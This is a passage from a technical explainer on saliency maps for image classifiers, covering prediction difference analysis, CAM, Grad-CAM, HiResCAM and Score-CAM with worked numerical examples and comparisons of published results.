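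To compare the maps, Gu and Tresp covered the image at each map's highest value with a 9 × 9 patch of a constant average colour and measured how far the log-odds of the class fell. Over 1,000 images, the drop was larger for contextual PDA than for PDA or LIME. It is somewhat surprising that PDA did worse than contextual PDA, because PDA measures the effect of removing one patch from an otherwise intact image. Part of the gap could arise because PDA uses sampled fills rather than a constant colour and averages over overlapping patches. The test also checks only the peak of each map.

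Contextual PDA needs a classifier that can recognise enlarged fragments. Gu and Tresp say it works best with classifiers that tolerate changes of scale and position, and is unsuitable for networks trained on centred objects, such as the MNIST digits. A very small patch may contain nothing recognisable, and a very large one blurs the map.

Contextual PDA also fails on evidence that counts only in combination, which PDA handles well. Suppose a classifier outputs min(x1, x2), ignores x3, and receives the input (1, 1, 1), with absent features set to 0. PDA gives (1, 1, 0), which fairly describes the classifier. In contextual PDA, each feature alone gives a prediction of 0, so all three values are 1, and the irrelevant third feature looks as important as the others. A photograph could have the same structure if a class depended on the arrangement of several parts, none of which the network recognised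 alone.

### Fills that add or restore evidence

PDA replaces a patch with new content, and the network responds to this content as well as to the loss of the old. Gu and Tresp warn that a sampled patch can add unexpected evidence. In the worst case, it might act like an adversarial perturbation, a small change that makes a network misclassify an image, although they consider this rare with random samples. In their example maps, PDA placed its strongest negative values on parts of the target object rather than on distracting surroundings, where one would expect them. This may be a symptom of the same problem, and they attribute it to altered images that do not resemble the training data.

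The small classifier shows how much a map can depend on the fill. For the original strip (2, 0, 1, 2), the table gives the weight of evidence for class A, in bits, when one fixed brightness replaces each removed pixel.

| Fill | Pixel 1 = 2 | Pixel 2 = 0 | Pixel 3 = 1 | Pixel 4 = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 5.77 | 0 | 0 | −2.89 |
| Always 1 | 2.89 | 2.89 | 0 | 0 |
| Always 2 | 0 | 5.77 | 0 | 0 |
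| Average over all three (PDA) | 3.88 | 3.88 | 0 | −0.50 |

Filling pixel 2 with black cannot show its importance, because the pixel is already black and doesn't change. At pixel 4, a black fill creates a new edge, which makes the original pixel look like strong evidence against A. Averaging over different fills reduces both errors.

Other fills have similar weaknesses. Covert and colleagues argue that blurring doesn't fully remove a feature, because part of the original content remains. They add that it fails on large, smooth objects such as mountains, which look much the same after blurring. The Gaussian fill in PDA follows the colours around the patch and can continue a blue sky, but it can't draw a missing eye because it uses only averages and covariances.

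*Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) replaced such fills with the output of generative networks trained to complete images. PDA tests patches one at a time, whereas the paper's method, FIDO, searches for the smallest set of pixels that preserves the classifier's confidence when a generator fills in the rest. FIDO learns the probability of keeping each pixel, and these probabilities form the map. One image takes about a minute on a graphics processor.

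The researchers also tried the reverse search, for the smallest region whose replacement destroys the prediction. It produced more artefacts, especially with weak fills. They suspect this is because the image is too easily pushed towards any of the 999 other classes. PDA also looks for drops in the prediction, so it could have the same weakness.

Chang and colleagues ran FIDO with six fills on a ResNet, using the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Lower numbers are better in both result columns.

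| Fill | What replaces the removed pixels | Localization error | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average colour of the training images | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| Blur | A blurred copy of the image | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| Random | A random colour with noise | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| Local | The average of the kept pixels nearby | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| VAE | The output of an image-completion network | 50.2% | 0.433 |
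| CA-GAN | The output of a stronger image-completion network | 57.0% | −0.021 |

Localization error is the share of images for which a box around the highlighted pixels fails to match the labelled object. The saliency metric favours small boxes whose contents the classifier still recognises when cropped and enlarged. The strongest generator has the best saliency metric but the worst localization error, close to the 59.7% obtained by boxing the whole image. Chang and colleagues reply that their maps mark small regions and useful context, which need not fill a box drawn by a person. In a picture of a tench, a kind of fish, FIDO highlighted part of the net around it. If the classifier uses the net to recognise the fish, a map that correctly highlights the net will score worse on a localization test.

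A strong generator can also restore the evidence that PDA is meant to remove. In a separate test on 1,000 images, Chang and colleagues deleted random pixels, and the two generative networks restored more of the correct class's probability than the other fills did. The researchers count this as an advantage because scattered deletions shouldn't destroy the information about the object. In PDA, however, it makes conditional sampling even more likely to give predictable patches low values. For example, a patch of zebra gets a value near zero if the generator redraws its stripes.

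In a test with synthetic data, Blücher and colleagues found that as two features became perfectly correlated, their PDA values under conditional sampling tended to zero, while Shapley values split the credit evenly. They regard the zeros as a sign of reliability, because any nonzero value must then come from the model and not from the correlation.

A few of the filled images are therefore worth checking alongside the map. Visible seams or strange textures suggest that the network may be reacting to the fill. A fill that looks just like the original suggests that a low value reflects how predictable the patch is. Chang and colleagues note that the quality of their generator limits their results, and expect this limit to ease as generators improve. Better generators would produce fewer artefacts but also restore more of the removed evidence.

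### Superpixels and several scales

Square patches cut across objects, and sliding them over every position is slow. Seo and colleagues replaced them with superpixels, connected regions of similar colour. They divide the image separately into 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 regions, remove each region in turn and average the five resulting maps. This takes 62 altered images, compared with hundreds of thousands for the sliding patch. One map took about 5 seconds on GoogLeNet.

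Larger regions also reduce saturation when one region contains all the redundant evidence. In a photograph of two dogs, one of them a Samoyed, each dog fell within a single superpixel in the 16-region division. Erasing the Samoyed lowered the probability of its class from 70.63% to 0.01%. Erasing the other dog or the grass had little effect, which suggests that the network can tell the breeds apart. If both dogs had been Samoyeds, each would probably have hidden the importance of the other, as the two zebras did.

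The fill relies on the assumption that the edges of a photograph mostly show background. The method collects the average colours of the superpixels along the image border and keeps the largest group of similar colours. It then replaces each removed pixel with a colour drawn from a normal distribution around that group's centre. This works less well if the object reaches the border or the background has several colours. The method also uses only one random fill per region, whereas PDA averages over several.

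Seo and colleagues observe that the segmentation scale strongly affects the maps. A violin that filled much of its picture showed up well with coarse regions, while a smaller Samoyed needed 8 or more. Averaging over scales avoids having to choose one, but a region boundary that appears at several scales will also appear in the map. The crisp outline of a dog then comes from the segmentation algorithm and is not evidence that the network used it. The method also sets negative differences to zero, which removes evidence against the class.

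In their evaluation on 100 images, the maps matched the object's shape better than those of five other methods, including PDA, LRP and Grad-CAM. Each image showed one object on a white background, which made it easy to segment and made border colours an ideal fill. A map that matches the object's shape may still be unfaithful, since the network may use only part of the object.

Contextual PDA cannot use superpixels in the same way, because it has to enlarge each patch to a square input. Gu and Tresp chose square patches for this reason.

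### Removing one patch or many

PDA removes one patch at a time from an otherwise full image, so it cannot directly show how patches work together. *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) compares PDA with other methods that simulate a removal. The table lists PDA alongside three methods that also explain a single prediction. Occlusion, a simpler method, covers a patch with a constant value.

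| Method | How it removes features | How it summarises the results |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Sets them to zero | Removes one feature at a time |
| PDA | Averages over conditional fills | Removes one feature at a time |
| SHAP | Averages over conditional or marginal fills | Computes Shapley values |
| FIDO with CA-GAN | Uses a generative network | Selects a small set that keeps the prediction high |

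PDA and SHAP can use the same fills and explain the same output, and then differ only in the last column. If u(S) is the prediction when the classifier knows only the features in a set S, and D is the set of all d features, PDA computes

u(D) − u(D without i).

The Shapley value of feature i also measures what the feature adds, but it does so for every set S of the other features and takes a weighted average:

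φ(i) = (1/d) Σ [u(S with i) − u(S)] / C(d − 1, |S|).

Here |S| is the size of the set, and C(d − 1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. Equivalently, we can reveal the features one at a time in every possible order and average what feature i adds when revealed. PDA considers only the orders in which feature i comes last, while contextual PDA ranks features by what they would add if they came first.

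In the small classifier, for example, if pixels 3 and 4 stay known, the log-odds of class A are 0.82 bits with both left pixels (1 and 2) unknown, 1.89 bits with either one known and 5.77 bits with both known. Pixel 1 adds 1.07 bits if it becomes known first and 3.88 bits if it becomes known second. Its Shapley value is the average, 2.48 bits. Pixel 2 has the same value, and together they account for the full gain of 4.95 bits. PDA gives each pixel 3.88 bits, because each completes an edge that the other has already half established.

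For max(1, 1, 0), with absent features set to 0, the Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5, 0), the same as in contextual PDA. They are also (0.5, 0.5, 0) for min(x1, x2) with the irrelevant third feature, so the Shapley value handles both examples. However, it does not distinguish two features that are each sufficient from two that are both necessary, whereas PDA gives (0, 0, 0) in the first case and (1, 1, 0) in the second.

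Covert and colleagues favour the Shapley value because it accounts for interactions that methods removing one feature at a time neglect. It is also the only one of these summaries whose feature scores always add up to the prediction minus the prediction with nothing known. For 50 superpixels, the exact calculation requires predictions for about 10^15 sets, so practical versions approximate it. Blücher and colleagues object that most of these sets leave out a large part of the image, which is very hard to fill in realistically. PDA replaces only the part in question, so the altered image stays closer to real data.

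### Measuring joint effects

Blücher and colleagues keep PDA's single removals and add a separate measurement for pairs. Let PD(Y) be the prediction difference for a part Y, and PD(Y, Z) the difference when Y and Z are both unknown. The joint effect is

J(Y, Z) = PD(Y, Z) − PD(Y) − PD(Z).

To derive the joint effect, they write the model's output as the sum of a constant, a term that depends only on Y, a term that depends only on Z and a remainder that depends on both. All terms except the constant are zero at the actual image. The joint effect is the prediction difference of the remainder. If the output is the sum of a function that doesn't depend on Y and one that doesn't depend on Z, the remainder is zero everywhere, so the joint effect is 0.

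They apply the measure to an example that earlier researchers had used to criticize methods like PDA. Two features are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. This is Gu and Tresp's saturated classifier without the third feature. At the input (1, 1), each single difference is 0. With both features unknown, the average output is 3/4, so the joint difference is 1 − 3/4 = 1/4. The joint effect is also 1/4, so it captures the evidence that the single differences miss. For two parts that support a class, a clearly positive joint effect suggests that each can substitute for the other.

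The measure can also be negative. In the small classifier, J for pixels 1 and 2 is 4.95 − 3.88 − 3.88 = −2.81 bits. Its size depends strongly on how one compares predictions. The same pair has a joint effect of only about −0.01 bits with differences of log-probabilities, which Blücher and colleagues use for classifiers, and −4/9 with differences of the class score. So a joint effect near zero on one scale doesn't prove that two parts act independently in the network.

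Blücher and colleagues offer a second way to divide the result. Their shielded main effect is the difference a feature makes when its partner is already unknown, whereas the ordinary main effect is measured with the partner known. At (1, 1) in the example, the shielded main effect is 1/4 for each feature and the shielded joint effect is −1/4, so the total is still 1/4. The Shapley value averages the ordinary and shielded main effects, which gives 1/8 per feature.

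Blücher and colleagues show that the rules "at least one", "both" and "exactly one" have the same shielded joint effects up to a constant factor, so you can't tell from a joint effect what kind of rule the model applies. They take this as a warning against guessing the correct interaction for a function that seems simple.

Joint effects were tested on a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, trained to imitate a known function of four independent features with one interaction, between the first two. The joint effects recovered the shape of that interaction and agreed qualitatively with the results of a Shapley-based interaction measure.

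For images, they trained a network on the MNIST digits, calibrated it and divided each digit into about 50 superpixels. A generative network supplied 600 fills per measurement. The single-part maps looked reasonable and highlighted, for instance, the characteristic empty spaces in a 4 and a 5. Measuring all 1,225 pairs would take 735,000 forward passes per digit, so they measured only the joint effect of the highest-valued superpixel with each of the others, which takes about 29,000 passes.

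This selection reduces the computation needed for joint effects, but it can miss evidence that saturation hides. If two superpixels are interchangeable, both have low single values, and neither is likely to become the reference. Three interchangeable superpixels are even harder to detect, because removing any two leaves the third in place, so every pair has a joint effect of 0. Blücher and colleagues can extend the formula to larger groups, but a complete account requires about 2^N terms for N superpixels, and they caution that estimates of higher-order effects may be numerically unreliable.

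## Computing a class activation map

CAM computes its map by rearranging the sum that gives the class score, so it needs only one forward pass, while PDA can need hundreds of thousands.

### Splitting the class score

Let f_k(x, y) be the activation of feature map k at position (x, y), F_k the sum of that feature map over all positions, and w_k^c the weight of F_k for class c. With no bias, the class score is

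S(c) = Σ_k w_k^c F_k = Σ_k w_k^c Σ_(x,y) f_k(x, y).

The network adds up the positions first and the feature maps second. Since both steps are sums, Zhou and colleagues exchange them:

S(c) = Σ_(x,y) Σ_k w_k^c f_k(x, y).

The inner sum gives one number per position, and these numbers form the class activation map:

M_c(x, y) = Σ_k w_k^c f_k(x, y).

The values of the map add up exactly to the class score.

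In the small classifier, class A has the weights (1, 1) and class B has the weights (1, −1), so the class activation map is the sum of the two feature maps for A and their difference for B.

| | Left position | Right position | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| f2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Map for A: f1 + f2 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Map for B: f1 − f2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Map for A minus map for B | 4 | 0 | 4 |

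The network found both brightness and an edge at the left position. The brightness adds 2 points to class B's score and the edge subtracts 2, so B's value there is 0.

The right position contributes 3 points to both scores, so it does not affect the classifier's choice between A and B. Subtracting B's map from A's gives (4, 0), which sums to the difference between the scores and shows that the classifier prefers A because of the left position.

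### Which networks qualify

*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) describes the "CAM architecture" as convolutional layers followed by global average pooling and one fully connected layer, in which every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. If another fully connected layer with a ReLU came between the pooling and the scores, we could no longer swap the order of the pooling sum and the weighted sum. *Grad-CAM* (2016) extends CAM to such networks.

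A bias has no spatial position, so the map cannot include it. *CNN Attention Guidance for Improved Orthopedics Radiographic Fracture Classification* (2022) pools with a true average and keeps the bias. The class score is then the mean of the map plus the bias, so the map still accounts for everything in the score that depends on the image.

GoogLeNet and the ResNets already end in the required way. AlexNet and VGG have several fully connected layers, which the user must replace. The whole procedure is:

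1. If necessary, replace the layers after the last convolutional layer with global average pooling and one linear layer, and fine-tune the network, which means training it further from its existing weights.
2. Run the network once on the image and keep the last feature maps.
3. Choose a class, multiply each feature map by its weight for that class, and add up the results.
4. Enlarge the map to the size of the image.

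If step 1 changes the network, the map explains the new network. The original may have relied on different evidence for the same picture.

*Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (2021) shows that a network can apply the linear layer at every position before pooling, instead of after, and produce the same output. In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues recommend this order because it simplifies the code. Their example, ResNet-50, has 1,000 classes and 2,048 final feature maps of 7 × 7 positions. In the new order, the network computes a 7 × 7 map for each class before it computes the scores, so a single forward pass yields all 1,000 maps with negligible extra memory.

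The final layer can be trained separately from the rest of the network. Zhou and colleagues also trained linear support vector machines, a type of classifier that computes a weighted sum, on the pooled features. They used these classifiers' weights to make maps for actions, scenes and bird species.

### Resolution and type of pooling

Zhou and colleagues call the size of the last feature maps the mapping resolution. They found that networks located objects better when this resolution was higher, so they removed several convolutional layers from some of their networks. In VGG, they removed everything after the last convolutional layer, including a pooling layer that halves the resolution. In *Visual Concept Recognition and Localization via Iterative Introspection*, Rosenfeld and Ullman (2016) note that this gives a map of 14 × 14 positions for a 224 × 224 pixel image, instead of the 7 × 7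 it would have with the pooling layer. Each position in the larger map corresponds to a square 16 pixels wide, rather than 32.

Zhou and colleagues added a convolutional layer with 1,024 filters of size 3 × 3 to each shortened network, followed by global average pooling and the linear layer. They fine-tuned the networks on the 1.3 million training images of the ImageNet competition. Training from scratch gave similar results.

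They also compared average pooling with max pooling, which keeps only the largest value of each feature map. Training with average pooling encourages a network to respond to every part that helps identify an object, because each response raises the average. With max pooling, weaker responses elsewhere don't affect the score, so training does less to make the network respond to more than one part.

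With max pooling, the map also no longer shows how much each position contributes to the score. In the small classifier, max pooling would give F1 = 3, from the right position, and F2 = 2, from the left. The score of A would be 5, with 2 points from the left and 3 from the right. The weighted feature maps would still add up to (4, 3), which totals 7 instead of 5 and ranks the left position first.

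### Enlarging the map

The exact division of the score ends at the last convolutional layer. The simplest way to reach the pixels is to copy each value to the pixels beneath it. In the small classifier, this turns A's map (4, 3) into

(4, 4, 3, 3).

These values add up to 14 instead of 7. Dividing them by 2 would restore the total, but pixels 1 and 2 would still have equal values. The left position contributes (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1 to A's score as long as both filters are active. Pixel 2 cancels out, so pixel 1 accounts for all 4 points from this position. The enlarged map cannot show this because CAM does not trace the score back through the convolutional layers.

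Most software interpolates between the values at neighbouring positions instead of copying them. Linear interpolation gives (4, 3.75, 3.25, 3). Pixels 1 and 2 now differ, but only because pixel 2 lies closer to the right position. The smooth outlines of a CAM heatmap also come from interpolation and contain no extra information about the network. When a map of 14 × 14 positions is enlarged to an image of 224 × 224 pixels, each position becomes 256 pixels, so the total of the enlarged map is 256 times that of the original.

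Software usually rescales the values as well. Mucsányi and colleagues describe two common versions. Max normalization sets negative values to 0, which removes any evidence against the class, and divides the rest by the largest value. Min-max normalization subtracts the smallest value and divides the result by the range.

| | Original map | Max normalization | Min-max normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
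| Class A | (4, 3) | (1, 0.75) | (1, 0) |
| Class B | (0, 3) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

After either step, both maps peak at 1, although A's score is more than twice B's. Min-max normalization also makes the right position look irrelevant to A, even though it supplies 3 of A's 7 points. Mucsányi and colleagues add that a single extreme value can make all the other differences in a map invisible.

The direction of the scale can vary too. In version 0.4.0 of MONAI, a software library for medical imaging, the default function maps the smallest value to 1 and the largest to 0. Anyone comparing maps between classes or images should therefore save the values before the software rescales them.

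Another problem is that a position's receptive field can be much larger than the square of pixels beneath it. Zhang and Günther (2026) examined this in *FAME* by gradually changing an image to drive the activations at one position towards zero, then recording which pixels had changed. When ResNet101 was given a picture of a bear, some of the 7 × 7 positions depended on a small part such as the head or an ear, while others depended on much of the body and the background. In the deeper face recognition networks, positions at the top of the map depended on the centre of the face, but in a shallower one they depended mostly on nearby pixels.

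Zhang and Günther conclude that CAM-based maps are unreliable. Their evidence consists of example pictures, which show that the mismatch occurs but not how often it matters. Draelos and Carin consider enlargement acceptable because convolutional networks typically preserve spatial relationships. Mucsányi and colleagues say that enlargement has no theoretical justification, but that the resulting maps do fairly well in tests.

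Mucsányi and colleagues also compare CAM with segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel. Training penalises a segmentation network if its output at a position describes the wrong part of the image. A network for CAM learns only from whole-image labels, so its training doesn't require the evidence for an object to appear at that object's position.

CAM cannot resolve small objects. To recover some of the lost detail, *FeatUp* (2024) trains a separate model to enlarge the feature maps from 14 × 14 to 224 × 224 before computing the map. The CAM variant in *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) still uses simpler processing, smoothing its coarse map slightly and resizing it to match the image.

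### Maps of natural pictures

The maps of Zhou and colleagues often highlight one characteristic part of an object, such as the head of a briard (a breed of dog), the plates of a barbell or the bell in a bell cote. For actions, the maps tend to highlight the object in use, such as the toothbrush for "brushing teeth" or the chainsaw for "cutting trees", rather than the person.

Class activation maps can show that a classifier uses different parts of the same picture as evidence for different classes. Zhou and colleagues computed maps of the five most likely classes for a photograph labelled "dome". The map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part of the building, and the map for "palace", which also fitted the picture, highlighted the flat lower part.

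Maps for competing classes can also look much alike. Rosenfeld and Ullman tested this on pictures of 40 human actions. In each picture, they placed one square window at the peak of the map for the correct class and another at the peak for the highest-scoring wrong class. They measured the overlap as intersection over union, which is the area the two windows share divided by the total area they cover. The average was 0.638, where 1 would mean identical windows. Large windows can overlap even if their centres differ, so the number partly depends on window size.

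Rosenfeld and Ullman attribute the overlap to the similar appearance of the classes. The map for "writing on a book" highlighted hands in pictures of people reading or cutting vegetables. The map for "shooting an arrow" highlighted fishing rods and a violinist's bow. A map that highlights a sensible region is therefore not evidence that the classifier chose the right class.

Zhou and colleagues also used the maps to look for patterns across collections of pictures. In 4,675 pictures of 10 kinds of scene, where people had labelled every object, they counted which objects overlapped most with the high values. These objects were often typical of the scene. The researchers also trained a classifier to tell 350 street pictures containing text apart from pictures of outdoor scenes, and its maps highlighted the text. They did not separate training and test pictures in these experiments, so the results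 may not carry over to new pictures.

The weights are informative even without a map. Zhou and colleagues ranked them for one class to identify the filters that contributed most to it. For "living room", these included filters that respond to sofas, tables and fireplaces.

### Locating objects without labelled boxes

Zhou and colleagues mainly evaluated CAM by how well it located objects. They trained their networks on class labels alone, without boxes marking the objects. To draw a box, they kept the positions above 20% of the map's maximum and enclosed the largest connected region. In the small classifier, the threshold for A would be 0.8. Both positions exceed it, so the box would cover the whole strip.

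The table shows their results on the ImageNet validation set. GAP marks the networks with global average pooling that they adapted for CAM, and GMP marks one with max pooling. AlexNet\*-GAP has two extra convolutional layers. A top-1 error means the network's first prediction is wrong, and a top-5 error means none of its first five predictions is right. For localization, a prediction is right only if both the class and the box are correct. The last column, calculated from the two top-5 errors, gives the share of correctly classified images that also have a correct box.

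| Network and type of map | Top-1 classification error | Top-5 classification error | Top-5 localization error | Correct box if recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet-GAP, CAM | 35.0% | 13.2% | 43.00% | 66% |
| VGGnet-GAP, CAM | 33.4% | 12.2% | 45.14% | 62% |
| GoogLeNet-GMP, CAM | 35.6% | 13.9% | 45.26% | 64% |
| Original GoogLeNet, CAM | 31.9% | 11.3% | 49.34% | 57% |
| AlexNet\*-GAP, CAM | 44.9% | 20.9% | 49.53% | 64% |
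| Original GoogLeNet, gradient map | 31.9% | 11.3% | 50.55% | 56% |
| Original VGGnet, gradient map | 31.2% | 11.4% | 51.46% | 55% |

Adapting the networks made them somewhat less accurate. VGG's top-1 error rose from 31.2% to 33.4%. AlexNet's rose the most, from 42.6% to 51.1%, but the two extra layers reduced it to 44.9%. Zhou and colleagues put the usual loss at 1–2%, which fits the top-5 errors better than the top-1 errors.

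The original GoogLeNet classified images better than GoogLeNet-GAP but located objects less well. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker localization to the original network's coarser map, which has 7 × 7 positions. The networks also differ in their final layers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of resolution. Replacing average pooling with max pooling in GoogLeNet-GAP barely changed the classification error but raised the localization error by about 2 percentage points.

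On the competition's test set, GoogLeNet-GAP had a top-5 localization error of 42.9%. Zhou and colleagues lowered this to 37.1% without improving the maps, by choosing the five boxes differently. They drew a tight and a loose box for each of the two most likely classes, and one loose box for the third. They adopted this rule because it helped on the validation set, which had labelled boxes. AlexNet, trained with labelled boxes, had an error of 34.2%. The gap between GoogLeNet-GAP and AlexNet is small, but GoogLeNet is a stronger network, and a GoogLeNet trained with boxes reached 26.7%.

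The threshold of 20% became a convention. *CREAM* (2022) argues that it is too high to cover a whole object and that adjusting it is not enough to repair CAM. In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020), Choe, Oh and colleagues found that the best threshold depends on the data and the network. They compared CAM with five later methods, several of which tried to spread the map over more of the object, using the best threshold for each. On average across three networks, CAM drew a correct box for 63.5% of ImageNet images, and the best later method improved on this by only 0.3 percentage points.

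### Localization and the classifier's reasons

A box counts towards the localization score only if the predicted class is also correct, so a weak classifier gets a poor score even if its maps are good. AlexNet\*-GAP has a higher localization error than VGGnet-GAP, but when the predicted class is correct, its box is correct slightly more often. Choe and colleagues avoid this problem by always using the map for the correct class.

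A map can also score fairly well without any information from the classifier. Choe and colleagues used a round blob in the centre of every ImageNet image as the map, and it gave a correct box for 52.5% of them. CAM scored 11 percentage points higher, so its maps do contain information about where objects are, but much of its score comes from photographers' habit of centring their subjects.

Conversely, a faithful map can get a poor score, as with the tench and its net. Choe and colleagues give the example of ducks, which people usually photograph on water. Water may be better evidence for a duck than its feet, which are rarely visible, and in that case no threshold could separate the duck from its background. A faithful map also gets a poor score if the classifier recognises a dog by its head alone, because the box must enclose the whole dog.

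Zhou and colleagues' experiment with 200 species of birds comes closer to testing whether the highlighted regions matter for classification. A classifier trained on features of the whole pictures identified 63.0% of the birds correctly. When the researchers cropped the pictures to the CAM boxes and retrained the classifier, accuracy rose to 67.8%, compared with 70.5% for boxes drawn by people. Only 41.0% of the CAM boxes met the usual standard of an intersection over union of at least 0.5, so a box could help the classifier without fitting the bird closely. The cropped regions clearly contained useful evidence, but because the second classifier learned from the crops, its accuracy does not show that the first one relied on the same regions.

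## Class activation maps for other networks, and how they mislead

CAM works only on networks that end in global pooling and a single linear layer. Its successors keep the weighted sum of feature maps but compute the weights differently, so they also work on networks like the original VGG. Most of them can highlight positions that the network does not use.

### Weights from gradients

Grad-CAM, one of the most popular successors, starts from the gradient of the class score S(c) with respect to each activation f_k(x, y). It averages this gradient over the Z positions of the feature map to get the weight

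α_k = (1/Z) Σ_(x,y) ∂S(c)/∂f_k(x, y).

The map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to 0:

L_c(x, y) = ReLU(Σ_k α_k f_k(x, y)).

This takes one forward pass and a backward pass through the last few layers, with no retraining.

On a CAM network, Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM, apart from a constant factor and the clipping of negative values. With average pooling and no bias, the class score is

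S(c) = Σ_k w_k^c · (1/Z) Σ_(x,y) f_k(x, y).

The derivative with respect to any activation of feature map k is therefore w_k^c / Z. It is the same at every position, so its average, α_k, is also w_k^c / Z. The weighted sum equals the class activation map M_c divided by Z, and the ReLU then sets its negative values to zero. With sum pooling, Z = 1, so in the small classifier Grad-CAM gives (4, 3) for class A and (0, 3) for class B, just as CAM does.

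*Grad-CAM* justifies its ReLU by arguing that negative values probably belong to other classes in the picture. On ImageNet, omitting the ReLU raised the localization error from 59.65% to 74.98%. This supports using the ReLU to find objects, but the ReLU also hides evidence against the class. For the difference S(B) − S(A) in the small classifier, the weighted sum is (−4, 0), which the ReLU turns into a blank map. Reversing the sign of the gradients gives (4, 0), which recovers the hidden evidence.

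One experiment in *Grad-CAM* used the maps to find a bias. The researchers fine-tuned VGG-16 to distinguish doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. The network did well on other pictures from the search engine, but its accuracy was only 82% on a more balanced test set. Its maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. Of the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of pictures per class the same, accuracy rose to 90%. The maps suggested that the gender imbalance had caused the errors, and the improvement after retraining is stronger evidence that it had.

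A Grad-CAM map for a class does not show whether the network gives that class a high probability. In another example, tiny changes to a picture of a dog and a cat made VGG-16 predict "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, fell to about 10⁻²⁰, yet the map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. The researchers regard this as robustness. It is also a reason to check the class score and probability, because software rescales every map to the same range of colours, even when the class has a very low probability.

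Grad-CAM can use any convolutional layer, but in the researchers' examples the maps became less accurate in earlier layers, whose filters respond to simpler and more local patterns. To add finer detail, the researchers enlarge the map and multiply it by one from guided backpropagation, which modifies the gradient by keeping only positive values as it passes back through each ReLU. The result, Guided Grad-CAM, shows details such as a cat's stripes. However, Draelos and Carin cite earlier work showing that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the image, so sharp details do not prove that the network used them.

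### What averaging loses

In the original VGG, the first fully connected layer has a separate weight for every position of every feature map, so the gradient can differ between positions. Averaging the gradient over positions discards these differences.

In a small example, one feature map has two positions with activations f = (3, 1), and the class score is a weighted sum of the two, so the gradients are the weights. If the weights are (2, −2), the left position contributes 2·3 = 6 to the score and the right position contributes −2·1 = −2. Grad-CAM multiplies the feature map by the average gradient, which is 0 here, so its map is blank. The table adds two more cases.

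| Gradients | Contributions to the score | Average gradient | Grad-CAM map |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −2) | (6, −2) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| (4, −2) | (12, −2) | 1 | (3, 1) |
| (2, 0) | (6, 0) | 1 | (3, 1) |

In the second case, the right position lowers the score, but Grad-CAM gives it a positive value. In the third, the score does not depend on the right position, but Grad-CAM still highlights it. A single weight can scale or invert a feature map but cannot change its pattern.

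Draelos and Carin repair this with HiResCAM, which multiplies each activation by its own gradient before adding up the feature maps:

H_c(x, y) = Σ_k f_k(x, y) · ∂S(c)/∂f_k(x, y).

HiResCAM gives (6, −2), (12, −2) and (6, 0) for the three cases, which are the correct contributions. It is provably correct for any network in which a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer. The score in such a network is a bias plus a weighted sum of all activations, and the gradients are the weights, so HiResCAM's map is made up of the terms of that sum. On a CAM network, all the gradients within a feature map are equal, so HiResCAM, Grad-CAM and CAM agree before any clipping.

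The proof does not cover networks with several fully connected layers, such as the original VGG. In these networks, the gradient describes only small changes around the current activations. If the later layers computed min(f_left + f_right, 3), for example, the score for activations of (3, 1) would be 3 and both gradients would be 0. The HiResCAM map would be blank, although removing the left activation would lower the score to 1. This is the same saturation that affects PDA. When a trustworthy explanation is essential, Draelos and Carin recommend either CAM on a CAM network or HiResCAM on a network with one fully connected layer.

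They compared the two methods on photographs from the PASCAL VOC 2012 dataset, using a ResNet and a DenseNet that they had modified to end in one fully connected layer without pooling. Grad-CAM maps differed from the true contributions for all 20 classes, while HiResCAM maps matched them exactly, as the proof already guaranteed. People recruited online compared 250 pairs of maps for the ResNet and judged the Grad-CAM highlight to be larger for most classes. For dogs, 71% of answers called the Grad-CAM highlight larger and 14% the HiResCAM highlight. For potted plants, the figures were 22% and 68%.

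The difference can change a reader's conclusion. Draelos and Carin show chest scans in which a network detected lung abnormalities. The HiResCAM maps highlighted the lungs, but the Grad-CAM maps highlighted the heart and the body wall, as if the network had used the wrong organ. Their network was more complex than those in the PASCAL experiments, and the scans are selected examples, so they don't show how common the problem is.

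### Weights from altered images and feature maps

Score-CAM does not use gradients. *Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) argues that gradients can be noisy or vanish, and that a large gradient weight does not guarantee a large effect. In one example, three feature maps had Grad-CAM weights of 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021. When the researchers kept only the part of the image that each map highlighted, the map with the largest weight raised the class score least.

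Score-CAM computes the weights as follows:

1. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the image and rescale its values so that they run from 0 to 1.
2. Multiply the image by this mask, which keeps the highlighted parts and darkens the rest.
3. Run the network on the masked image and record how far the class score rises above its value for a baseline, such as a black image.
4. Apply a softmax to these increases, so that the weights of all feature maps are positive and sum to 1.

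The last step, the softmax, matters when a picture contains several classes. When Wang and colleagues used raw class scores as weights for a picture of a dog and a cat, the map for "tiger cat" highlighted both animals. When they applied the softmax to the scores, the map highlighted only the cat.

Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, leave the image unchanged and remove one feature map at a time. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, write the resulting weight as

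α_k = (S(c) − S(c without f_k)) / S(c),

where the second score comes from setting feature map k to 0.

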